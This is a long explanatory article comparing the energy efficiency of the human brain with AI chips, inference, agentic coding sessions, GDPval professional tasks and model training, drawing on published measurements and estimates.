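The H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same figure for the H100 and 2.1 trillion for Meta's MTIA, then the most efficient chip at that precision. Epoch AI's table of chips lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion operations a second, or 2.2 trillion per joule at 1,000 watts.

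Rubin, which went into production in 2026, is no better than the B200 by this measure. NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that its power rating was raised from 1,800 watts to 2,300. The chip therefore delivers about 1.7 trillion FLOP per joule at the new rating, or 2.2 trillion at the old one. Its advantage is in lower-precision arithmetic, where it performs about 7.6 trillion 8-bit operations or 15 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 2,300 watts.

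Halving the number of bits halves the energy needed to move a number and, by Dally's rule, cuts the energy of multiplying it to about a quarter. Using fewer bits also reduces accuracy, since 4 bits can represent only 16 values. Dally describes a test in which an early language model scored 87.5% on reading comprehension at full precision and lost 80 points after a plain conversion to 4 bits. Giving every group of 64 numbers its own scale factor reduced the loss to 0.7 points. The Nvidia test chip that ran this scheme reached almost 96 trillion operations per joule, above the central estimate for the brain. But the chip held only 141 kilobytes of memory, so it demonstrated low-energy arithmetic without having to move a large model's data through the chip.

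Lower precision doesn't always save energy. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. With 8 to 16 users, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, because converting between formats takes extra work and the batches were too small to keep the faster arithmetic units busy. With 65 to 256 users, the 8-bit version used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%.

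### Why peak figures overstate real efficiency

Some advertised figures depend on favourable data. NVIDIA's headline speed for Rubin, 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second, is a "sparse" specification, which includes multiplications the chip can skip because the model has zeros in the right places. The ordinary figure is 35 × 10¹⁵.

Heat and power also limit the chip's speed. Under sustained heavy arithmetic, the B200 reaches its 1,000-watt cap and slows its clock to stay there. Liu and colleagues found that it ran 13–21% faster during the first few hundred milliseconds, when it could draw about 1,100 watts, so short tests overstate its sustained speed. At the cap, the time a job takes is roughly its energy divided by 1,000 watts. Their matrix-multiplication program took slightly more clock cycles than Nvidia's best one, but it moved less data, used 5.6% less energy and finished about 5% sooner.

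The largest shortfall comes from waiting for memory. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second from HBM, so reading the 32-billion-weight model's 64 gigabytes of weights takes about 19 milliseconds. A lone user therefore gets about 50 tokens a second, which requires 3.3 trillion operations a second, or a third of one percent of the chip's peak.

Batching recovers much of this, but not all. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token with 512 users on a B200, or 0.42 trillion FLOP per joule, about a fifth of the chip's peak. On graduate-level science problems, where long chains of reasoning filled the memory and limited the batch to 128, the same model used 0.312 joules per token, or 0.2 trillion FLOP per joule, less than a tenth of the peak. Both FLOP per joule figures are slightly low because they exclude arithmetic on the KV cache.

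Peak ratings are more useful for comparing one chip with another. Based on their 16-bit ratings, a B200 should use 36% less energy than an H100 for the same work. Chung and colleagues found a median saving of 35% across 72 matched comparisons of LLMs, with individual results ranging from 82% less energy to 53% more.

### The gap per operation

The table shows whether the brain or AI hardware is more energy-efficient, and by what factor, at the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range for the brain (0.5, 50 and 5,000 trillion FLOP per joule).

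| Chip | Trillion FLOP per joule | If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s | If 10¹⁵ | If 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit peak | 1.4 | Chip by 3 | Brain by 36 | Brain by 3,600 |
| B200, 16-bit peak | 2.2 | Chip by 4 | Brain by 23 | Brain by 2,300 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W, 16-bit peak | 1.7 | Chip by 3 | Brain by 29 | Brain by 2,900 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W, 4-bit peak | 15 | Chip by 30 | Brain by 3 | Brain by 330 |
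| B200, measured with 512 users | 0.42 | About even | Brain by 120 | Brain by 12,000 |

Uncertainty about the brain changes the result by a factor of 10,000, while the choice of chip and workload changes it by a factor of about 36. Better measurements of chips can't settle the comparison while estimates for the brain remain so uncertain.

Some rows give a fairer comparison than others. The brain's figure is based on the power it draws in ordinary life, so it is better compared with a chip's measured efficiency than with a peak rating. Also, if a synapse stores only 4.7 bits, 16-bit arithmetic is more precise than the comparison requires. If Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic also achieves a fifth of its peak in real use, the brain would be about 16 times as efficient on Carlsmith's central estimate. That fraction is an assumption, but the most reasonable reading of the central estimate seems to be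 that the brain is between 10 and 100 times as efficient.

Counting synaptic signals gives a similar answer. If each signal counts as one multiplication and one addition, Olin-Ammentorp's range becomes 7 to 70 trillion FLOP per joule, or 5 to 50 times the H100's peak. Most of the 170 accelerators in his survey fall below the lower end of the brain's range, and the few that reach it mostly use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

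### Power outside the chip

All of these figures cover only the accelerator. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPUs take about 40% of the power in a leading AI data centre at full load. In its estimate, the rest of the server, including conventional processors and internal links, multiplies the GPUs' power draw by 1.53. Network switches and management machines multiply that total by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and power conversion losses multiply it by a further 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so an H100 drawing its full 700 watts would account for about 1,700 watts of the site's power draw.

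This is more than the 1,200 watts calculated from Google's proportions, partly because Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 applies at peak load, whereas Google's 9% is an average over ordinary operation. Using 9% instead of 40% raises the GPUs' share to 53%, within the 50–70% that Chung and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's estimate is also based mainly on Nvidia's reference designs, and actual sites may differ, particularly in cooling.

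NVIDIA's plans for Rubin are hard to reconcile with either overhead. The company puts 40,000 of the chips in a 100-megawatt site, which allows 2,500 watts per chip, including overhead. With Epoch AI's multiplier, a chip running at its full rating of 2,300 watts would need 5,600 watts, so the chips probably run well below that rating. NVIDIA's figure of 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second for the whole site is 40,000 times one chip's peak, so the site is unlikely to sustain it.

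Including the whole data centre raises the central estimate of the brain's efficiency advantage over the H100 from a factor of 36 to nearly 90. The advantage falls to about 17 if the human side also includes the whole body, at 100 watts.

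## Energy used per answer and per finished piece of work

An LLM on busy hardware uses much less energy per word than a speaker's brain, even though the brain uses less energy per operation. The difference is smaller for whole pieces of professional work, where the comparison depends mostly on how long the person takes and how often the AI fails.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compared the speaker's 6 joules per word, or 4 to 12 across the usual range of speaking speeds, with published measurements of 12 LLMs on Nvidia chips. The LLMs used less energy per word, and the difference was statistically significant. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for a model with 32 billion weights on a B200. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the speaker's 6. Adding the energy used by the rest of the data centre, assuming Google's proportions, raises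 that to about 0.5.

This holds only while hundreds of users share the chip. The same model would use roughly 20 joules per word if it served one person, three times as much as the speaker. The comparison also leaves out learning. Olin-Ammentorp notes that a person can take in new information and use it at once, whereas LLMs learn in a separate training phase.

Counting words also leaves out the thinking behind them. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) take 300 words an hour, Mark Twain's reported pace, as typical of authors. At that speed a writer's brain uses 240 joules per word, 40 times as much as a speaker's. Reasoning models also use extra energy per word of answer, because they write out intermediate steps first. If their final answers are as long as ordinary chat responses, the 25-fold increase in energy that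 Chung and colleagues measured on hard science problems would raise the figure from 0.3 to 7.5 joules per word of answer. That is slightly more than a speaker's brain uses and far less than a writer's at Twain's pace.

### Energy per chatbot answer

Several estimates for a single chatbot answer are around 0.3 Wh, although they count different things. Elsworth and colleagues obtained Google's 0.24 Wh from power readings across its data centres in May 2025. This figure, which Google calls the median prompt, is the average for one model. According to the procedure quoted in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), Google averaged the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

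*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), written for Microsoft Research, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per answer for models with more than 200 billion weights, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The calculation uses the rate at which H100 servers produce tokens, the power the servers draw and the overhead of the data centre. OpenAI gives an average of 0.34 Wh but doesn't state which energy uses it counts. Ostrovsky cites Epoch AI's figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, the only one of the four figures that explicitly includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

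At these rates, a person's brain uses about as much energy during a minute spent typing a question as the data centre uses to answer it.

Older estimates are much higher. Elsworth and colleagues list a 2023 calculation of about 3 Wh for GPT-3.5 and a measurement of 4 Wh for the open model BLOOM, which handled requests without batching. According to Oviedo and colleagues, widely cited figures overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20 because they are based on conditions unlike those of a large commercial service.

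The newer figures are easy to misuse in the other direction, because the energy used for a typical answer is a poor guide to the total. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled six kinds of request to large models like those leading companies run. They did not tune their energy model to the companies' figures, yet its median was 0.30 Wh per request. The mean was 0.80 Wh.

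| Type of request | Median | Mean | 95% of requests use less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Long document | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh | 1.04 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh | 1.70 Wh |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh | 2.75 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh | 5.30 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh | 20.4 Wh |

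The most demanding 1% of requests used 23% of the electricity, and the top 10% used 58%. These shares depend on the mix of requests, which Garland and Heneghan assumed rather than observed. But a university that multiplied a typical figure by the number of prompts its staff and students typed would clearly underestimate its electricity use, by a factor of about 3.4. This is partly because a few requests use far more electricity than a typical one, and partly because some prompts trigger further, unseen model calls.

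### Reasoning modes and agents

Many recent models can run with or without a reasoning mode, so researchers can measure how much energy reasoning adds on the same weights and hardware. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* reports 44 such comparisons. Turning reasoning on raised energy use about 3.7-fold on average, while accuracy gains varied widely between model families. On each of three sizes of hardware, at least one model without reasoning came within five points of the best score using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Tokens late in a long answer also took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as early ones, because the chip has more stored context to read by then and its energy use may be spread over fewer simultaneous requests.

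In the same measurements, models that scored above 80% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer. A contestant's brain, at 20 W, uses 60 Wh over the three-hour contest, or 12 Wh per correct answer for someone who solves five of the 15 problems. That is within the models' range, although the models' figures exclude the energy used by the rest of the server and the data centre.

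Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a query 15 times longer than usual takes 3.91 Wh, about 13 times the normal amount. If one query in ten were that long, total energy use would more than double. Agents use much more energy still. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many model calls, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser between them. At every step the software sends the whole session history back to the model, so the number of tokens it processes grows quickly even if the agent writes little.

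Couch, who works in software, analysed logs of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median session had 5 messages from the user, 19 responses from tools and 592,439 tokens in total. Couch estimated that the median session used 41 Wh and that a median working day, often with two or three agents running at once, used 1,300 Wh. The token counts are exact, but the conversion to energy is rough because Couch started from an Epoch AI estimate for a very long query to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and divided the energy among types of token in proportion to Anthropic's prices, an assumption Couch calls "pretty silly".

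The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a similar analysis in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Over eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 model calls that processed 3.2 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 96% were earlier context that the model read back from its cache, and only 0.4% were output. Hausfather's best estimate is that this used 170 kWh of data-centre electricity in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt, some 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt.

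Hausfather's estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two either way. Three published methods of converting tokens to energy gave totals from 70 to 330 kWh, or 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. The result depends heavily on the energy needed to reread a cached token, which Hausfather assumed to be 10% of the energy for a new one, with bounds of 1% and 25%. Anthropic has published no energy figures per token or per prompt that could resolve the uncertainty. The difference from Couch's sessions is mostly real, because Hausfather's median session made over a hundred model calls and processed around ten million tokens.

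A brain running at 20 watts would use 150 Wh in seven and a half hours. Hausfather's average of 3 kWh a day is a continuous 125 watts, roughly what a whole human body uses. But neither log records how long a person would have needed for the same work, so they can't show whether brains or AI hardware are more efficient.

### A test on professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes estimates of how long professionals take to complete work tasks. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned real work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI released 220 of these tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering drawing. The experts estimated that the public tasks take 404 minutes on average. A 20-watt brain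 uses 135 Wh in that time.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy an AI agent used per task. They gave GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, a terminal and a file editor, and ran it on a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs that worked on 20 tasks at once. They recorded the energy used by the GPUs, processors and memory from the start of each batch until its last task ended, including time spent waiting for tools, and split the power at each moment equally among the tasks still running. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then compared the agent's work on each task with an expert's without being told which was which. The paper's main measures are dollars of value and hours of labour saved per joule, but its energy readings can also be compared directly with a brain's energy use.

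GLM 5.2 took 23 minutes per attempt on average and used 0.43 megajoules, or 119 Wh, slightly less than the 135 Wh the expert's brain used. Anand reaches a similar conclusion from rougher numbers, comparing the same 135 Wh with 50 to 500 Wh for an agent.

This near tie is fragile, partly because the experts' times are uncertain. In their own summary statistics for the 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues report a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours, which are hard to reconcile with 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours). Zeinali and colleagues used a different set of recorded times, with a median of only 2.34 hours. Their figures imply that experts averaged about 3.2 hours, or 64 Wh of brain energy, on the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched or beat them.

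The AI won or tied on only 58% of the tasks. Including the energy used in failed attempts, each success took 206 Wh. The table shows the energy per success for eight of the paper's 13 occupation groups and compares it with the energy experts' brains used on the tasks where the AI succeeded.

| Occupation group | AI, per attempt | Success rate | AI, per success | Expert's time | Expert's brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
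| Personal care and service | 111 Wh | 96% | 116 Wh | 3.4 h | 68 Wh |
| Software development | 99 Wh | 80% | 123 Wh | 3.7 h | 73 Wh |
| Management | 100 Wh | 79% | 127 Wh | 3.4 h | 68 Wh |
| Engineering | 138 Wh | 69% | 199 Wh | 6.1 h | 122 Wh |
| Sales | 99 Wh | 55% | 179 Wh | 1.6 h | 33 Wh |
| Factory supervision | 153 Wh | 40% | 382 Wh | 9.0 h | 181 Wh |
| Office and administrative support | 168 Wh | 38% | 440 Wh | 3.3 h | 66 Wh |
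| Healthcare | 124 Wh | 28% | 438 Wh | 3.0 h | 61 Wh |

In all 13 groups the AI used more energy than the expert's brain, from 1.6 times as much in engineering to 7 times in healthcare. Differences in success rate explain more of this spread than differences in energy per attempt. Counting the expert's whole body at 100 watts multiplies the last column by five, and the AI then uses less energy than the expert in nine of the 13 groups. Each occupation contributed only five tasks, so any single row could easily change.

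Dividing by the success rate assumes that every new attempt is equally likely to succeed, which understates the energy the AI needs per finished task. When Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 four times on each task and counted the task as done if any attempt succeeded, energy use rose to 489 Wh per task, but the value of the accepted work rose by only 26%. Two attempts at the same task had the same outcome 78% of the time, compared with about half if success were random. Some tasks were too hard for the model, and retrying them with the same energy per attempt would not finish them.

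However, a product that loses to an expert's may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the losing work of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. The AI judge is another source of error. It agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons checked.

### Adding cooling, checking and the rest of the body

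Zeinali and colleagues measured only the server's energy use. Idle machines and cooling would add about a fifth if the proportions match Google's, or 60% by Epoch AI's multipliers for a site at full load. Someone also has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of a model's work, during which the brain uses 36 Wh. At a 58% success rate, an expert has to check an average of 1.7 attempts for each success.

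| What the comparison includes | AI system | Expert, 404 minutes | Expert, 3.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, against the brain alone | 119 Wh | 135 Wh | 64 Wh |
| Failed attempts | 206 Wh | 135 Wh | 64 Wh |
| Idle machines and cooling as well | 247 Wh | 135 Wh | 64 Wh |
| The checker's brain as well | 310 Wh | 135 Wh | 64 Wh |
| Whole bodies instead of brains | 560 Wh | 673 Wh | 320 Wh |

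With the checker's brain included, the AI uses two to five times as much energy as the expert's brain. With whole bodies counted instead of brains, it uses slightly less than the slower expert and considerably more than the faster one. The checker's body accounts for more than half of the final 560 Wh. This comparison probably overstates the burden of checking, because a three-hour task should take less than 109 minutes to review, and colleagues or supervisors often check an expert's work too.

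None of the rows includes the expert's computer. Zeinali and colleagues assume that a laptop in use draws 30 watts, which comes to about 200 Wh over 404 minutes, more than the brain uses.

In practice an expert might try the AI once and redo the task by hand if the result is poor. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the expected time of this approach, and it works equally well for energy:

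E = E(AI) + E(check) + (1 − *w*) × E(expert)

Here *w* is the chance that the AI succeeds. If one attempt uses 143 Wh including overhead, the check uses 36 Wh and *w* is 0.58, the AI route uses 236 Wh in total, compared with 135 Wh for the expert's brain alone. If we count whole bodies instead of just brains, the AI route uses 608 Wh and the expert working alone uses 673 Wh, so the AI route saves about 10%. If the expert needs only 3.2 hours, the AI route uses more energy, at 459 Wh compared with 320 Wh, still counting whole bodies.

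The choice of model and hardware matters as much as most of these corrections. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from Google, used 27 Wh per attempt and produced 56% as much accepted value as GLM 5.2. Qwen3.6-27B used 143 Wh per attempt on eight H100s but only 44 Wh on one, and the value of its work was nearly the same. Both Gemma and the single-chip Qwen used about 40% as much energy as GLM 5.2 per dollar of accepted work. If value is a fair guide to the number of successes, they used 80 to 90 Wh per success before overhead and checking, which is between the two estimates for the expert's brain. Leading closed models may succeed more often, but the companies haven't published energy figures, so nobody outside them can make the same comparison.

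GDPval also suits AI better than much real work does, because its tasks are self-contained and the prompts explain exactly what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing context, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring what was missing. Experts who use AI are also harder to match than unaided experts. They took about 23% less time under Zeinali and colleagues' weighting, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often, which would roughly double its energy per success.

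### Charging a person's whole life to the task

Two papers from 2024 reach results far more favourable to AI by counting much more than the energy the human worker's body uses. Tomlinson and colleagues start from a US resident's annual emissions of about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 1.7 kilograms an hour. Writing a 250-word page at Mark Twain's pace takes 50 minutes, so they attribute 1,400 grams to the page. They estimate that a ChatGPT query emits about 2 grams, most of which is its share of the emissions from training. In comparisons of two AI systems with writers in the United States and India, the AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page.

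Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to energy in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They compare the household electricity a person uses in the 100 minutes it takes to write a 500-word page with the roughly 20 Wh that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, uses for the same task. The table also counts the energy used by the brain and the body.

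| Energy charged to the human writer | Average power | Energy per page | Multiple of the LLM's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 33 Wh | 1.7 |
| Household electricity, India | 40 W | 66 Wh | 3.4 |
| Whole body | 100 W | 167 Wh | 9 |
| Household electricity, United States | 510 W | 850 Wh | 44 |
| All energy use, United States | 10,000 W | 16,800 Wh | 860 |

Changing only what counts as the human's energy use changes the ratio by a factor of 500. Household electricity is an odd boundary, since the Indian figure is less than half of what the writer's own body uses. The 20 Wh figure for the LLM is high by later standards. At the roughly 0.3 Wh of newer chat estimates, AI would use about a hundredth as much energy as the writer's brain alone. AI does so much better here than on GDPval because plain drafting is slow for people and easy for LLMs.

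The obvious objection is that if an LLM writes the page, the writer still eats and heats a home, so the data centre's energy is added to what the writer already uses. Ren and colleagues reply that an employer is in effect renting part of a person's life. Companies pay a salary that supports the whole person, not just the calories burned by typing, and Ren and colleagues think environmental accounting should also cover the whole person.

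The comparison with salaries doesn't answer the objection. An employer who replaces a worker stops paying the salary, but the worker's energy use continues. Ren and colleagues also apply their principle only in part. If the energy used over a person's entire life is attributed to their work, evenings and weekends must also be counted, and with 2,000 working hours a year the human figures would be more than four times as high. Tomlinson and colleagues count the writer's whole footprint but leave out the engineers who built the AI, on the grounds that they also leave out the writer's parents.

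For someone deciding whether to give a task to an AI system, the relevant quantity is the change in total energy use. Concentrated work adds only about 1 watt to the brain's normal power draw, so 404 minutes of it adds 7 Wh. GLM 5.2 uses 247 Wh per success, about 35 times as much, although saving 200 Wh of laptop use would offset most of the difference if the laptop stayed off when not needed for the task. Whole-life accounting is suited to estimating how much energy a society needs to support a given amount of work by people or by machines. Even then, the comparison depends on what the AI replaces. In an article from UC Irvine (2023), Tomlinson called AI "a train wreck" compared with a word processor but defended the comparison with a human collaborator.

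## Energy used in learning: training a model and raising a person

The brain's energy advantage is largest in learning. The final training run of a leading model uses as much energy as the brains of tens of thousands of people use while they grow up. But every person has to learn separately, whereas one trained model can serve hundreds of millions of users.

### Raising a person

Over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, a 20-watt brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh, or million watt-hours) and a 100-watt body uses 17.5 MWh.

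The brain figure of 3.5 MWh is too low, because children's brains use more energy than adults'. Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) describes a study that pooled brain scans and found that a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's. Christopher Kuzawa, the anthropologist who led the study, attributes the peak to the number of synapses, which is highest at around that age. Doubling the brain's power for all twenty years would give 7 MWh, so the true figure is between 3.5 and 7 MWh. The body figure is probably a little high. At age four the brain uses more than 40% of the child's energy, so if it draws about 40 watts, the whole child draws less than 100 watts.

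### Training a model

Estimates of training energy usually multiply the time the chips run by their power draw, then add the rest of the data centre:

energy = chip-hours × rated power × average load × other hardware × cooling and power losses

For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI estimates

246 million H100-hours × 700 W × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 310 GWh

A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh. The number of chip-hours is the least certain input, because Epoch AI inferred it from the resources behind Grok 3 and from vague public statements by xAI. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have probably used more, but their developers haven't published figures. According to Ostrovsky, the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

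| Energy counted for a person | Average power | Over 20 years | People per Grok 4 training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Whole body | 100 W | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| All energy use, United States | 9,200 W | 1,600 MWh | 190 |

Part of this gap comes from the hardware and part from the amount of arithmetic. Grok 4's training performed about 0.45 trillion FLOP per joule, counting the energy used by the whole site. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in twenty years, at 50 trillion FLOP per joule. Training therefore took about 800 times as much arithmetic as growing up, and each operation used about 110 times as much energy. A different estimate of the brain's computation would change these two factors but not their product, the 88,000-fold gap in energy.

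Smaller models need far less. The Allen Institute for AI used 1.6 GWh, or 460 brains' worth, for the final training of the 32-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3, its family of open models (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts the original training of Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, at roughly 5 GWh, not counting cooling.

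Olin-Ammentorp equates training a model with 10 billion weights to 25 years of human life at 100 watts, or 22 MWh. That is too low for recent models. The smaller Olmo 3, with only 7 billion weights, took 315 MWh before its variants split, 14 times as much. At the usual six operations per weight for each token, the total is roughly

FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

and a small model that learns from trillions of tokens can use more energy than a larger one that learns from fewer.

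### Experiments, failed runs and practice

Before a final training run, developers test different mixtures of data, search for good settings, and sometimes have to abandon a run. Morrison and colleagues found that this development work took 82% of the GPU time behind Olmo 3, excluding the generation of synthetic training data. Including data generation, the project used about 12.3 GWh, over six times the 1.95 GWh used by all the final runs. Similarly, the logged training runs for Apertus version 1.5 took about 2 million of the project's 9 million GPU-hours.

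Development's share seems to be growing. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, put the impact of development at about half that of training. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each needing its own experiments. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the final post-training of the reasoning version took 98 MWh, compared with 5.7 MWh for the version that only follows instructions. Generating practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the reasoning version's total.

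Companies' accounts support the same conclusion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) spending on computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If xAI's share was in that range, the work behind Grok 4 used 1,400 to 3,200 GWh, which is the energy 390,000 to 920,000 brains use in twenty years. This range is rough because it treats spending as a proxy for energy and includes research that may help later models.

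### Why models need so much more text

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. Estimates for older children vary more. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives 100 million to a billion. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age.

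The language models in the 2025 development study were each trained on up to 5.6 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 12,000 times as many words as a college-age person has encountered, and a person would need around 250,000 years to encounter that many. Even Pythia-160m, a tiny model by current standards, was trained on about 230 billion words. It then identified the grammatical sentence in 74% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

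Training an LLM on only as much text as a human learns from would take very little energy. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* describes a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 150 million tokens. By the formula above, one pass through that text takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At Grok 4's efficiency, this would use about 0.7 kWh, or as much energy as a brain uses in a day and a half. Ten passes at a tenth of that efficiency would still use only five months' worth. But models trained on so little text don't learn enough to be useful. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models were trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, their grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than those of models trained on synthetic text.

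Nobody has fully explained why children need so much less. Frank's study offers one clue, that children get better at learning. It models each word as a bucket that fills as the child hears it, with

ln(odds of saying the word) = ξ + κ ln(*t*/*a*₀) + ln *H* − δ

Here *t* is the child's age, *a*₀ a reference age, *H* the number of waking hours in which words accumulate, ξ the child's basic efficiency and δ the difficulty of the word. Every hour of listening counts equally if κ is 1, and later hours count for more if κ is larger.

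Frank fitted the model to repeated vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Average values of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the low end, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds of saying a given word by about 1,500, where a κ of 1 would only double them. Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1. This fits the usual scaling law for LLMs,

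*L* = *E* + *B*/*D*^β

where *L* is the prediction error, *D* the amount of data, *E* the error that no amount of data can remove, and *B* and β are constants. Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the removable error, so later data never becomes more useful in proportion.

Frank suggests that children's learning speeds up because their memory and processing mature, and because they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Simpler or better-ordered input is a less likely cause, because parents don't usually adjust their speech to a child's level, and presenting text in order of difficulty hasn't helped LLMs. The evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports on children up to age three, so it can't show how much of the total data gap this acceleration explains.

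Word counts also leave out much of what children learn from. A child can see a dog while hearing the word "dog", and can ask about it. *Reading Without a Reader* therefore treats its comparison as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Evolution also contributes, though it probably supplies learning methods more than knowledge. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate for the brain's synapses is 59 terabytes, so genes can't specify most of what an adult brain stores.

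LLMs also learn far more than one person, including dozens of languages and the basics of most professions. This breadth explains little of the energy gap. Raising one specialist for each of GDPval's 44 occupations would take 770 MWh at 100 watts per body, about 1/400 of the energy used in Grok 4's final training run.

### Dividing the energy among users

Because copying a trained model costs almost nothing, each task needs to carry only a share of the training energy:

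energy per task = energy to run the model + training energy / number of tasks

A person's upbringing can only be spread over the work of that one person.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's computing capacity as 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, an average of about 1.1 if it grew at a steady percentage rate. Roughly half went to R&D and half to serving around a billion users. Running at full capacity all year, the R&D half would use roughly 5,000 GWh, or 5 kWh per user, about as much as a brain uses in ten days.

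If energy use is split evenly between R&D and running the models, including a fair share of R&D doubles the energy attributed to each answer. That is consistent with Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh per chatbot message, which includes development, and with the figures of around 0.3 Wh that leave it out.

The same rule can be applied to the GDPval tasks, where each task the AI completed successfully took 247 Wh, including failed attempts and cooling. If an expert's twenty years of upbringing support a 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year, each working hour's share of the energy used during upbringing is 44 Wh for the brain alone, or 219 Wh for the whole body.

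| | Doing the task | Share of learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, per success | 247 Wh | 247 Wh | 494 Wh |
| Expert's brain, 404 minutes | 135 Wh | 295 Wh | 430 Wh |
| Expert's brain, 3.2 hours | 64 Wh | 140 Wh | 204 Wh |
| Expert's body, 404 minutes | 673 Wh | 1,475 Wh | 2,150 Wh |
| Expert's body, 3.2 hours | 320 Wh | 700 Wh | 1,020 Wh |

Including the energy used in learning doubles the AI's figure and roughly triples the expert's. The AI still uses more energy than the expert's brain, but only a quarter to half as much as the expert's whole body. The calculation leaves out checking, and it applies OpenAI's split to GLM 5.2, whose developer may spread its research over far fewer users.

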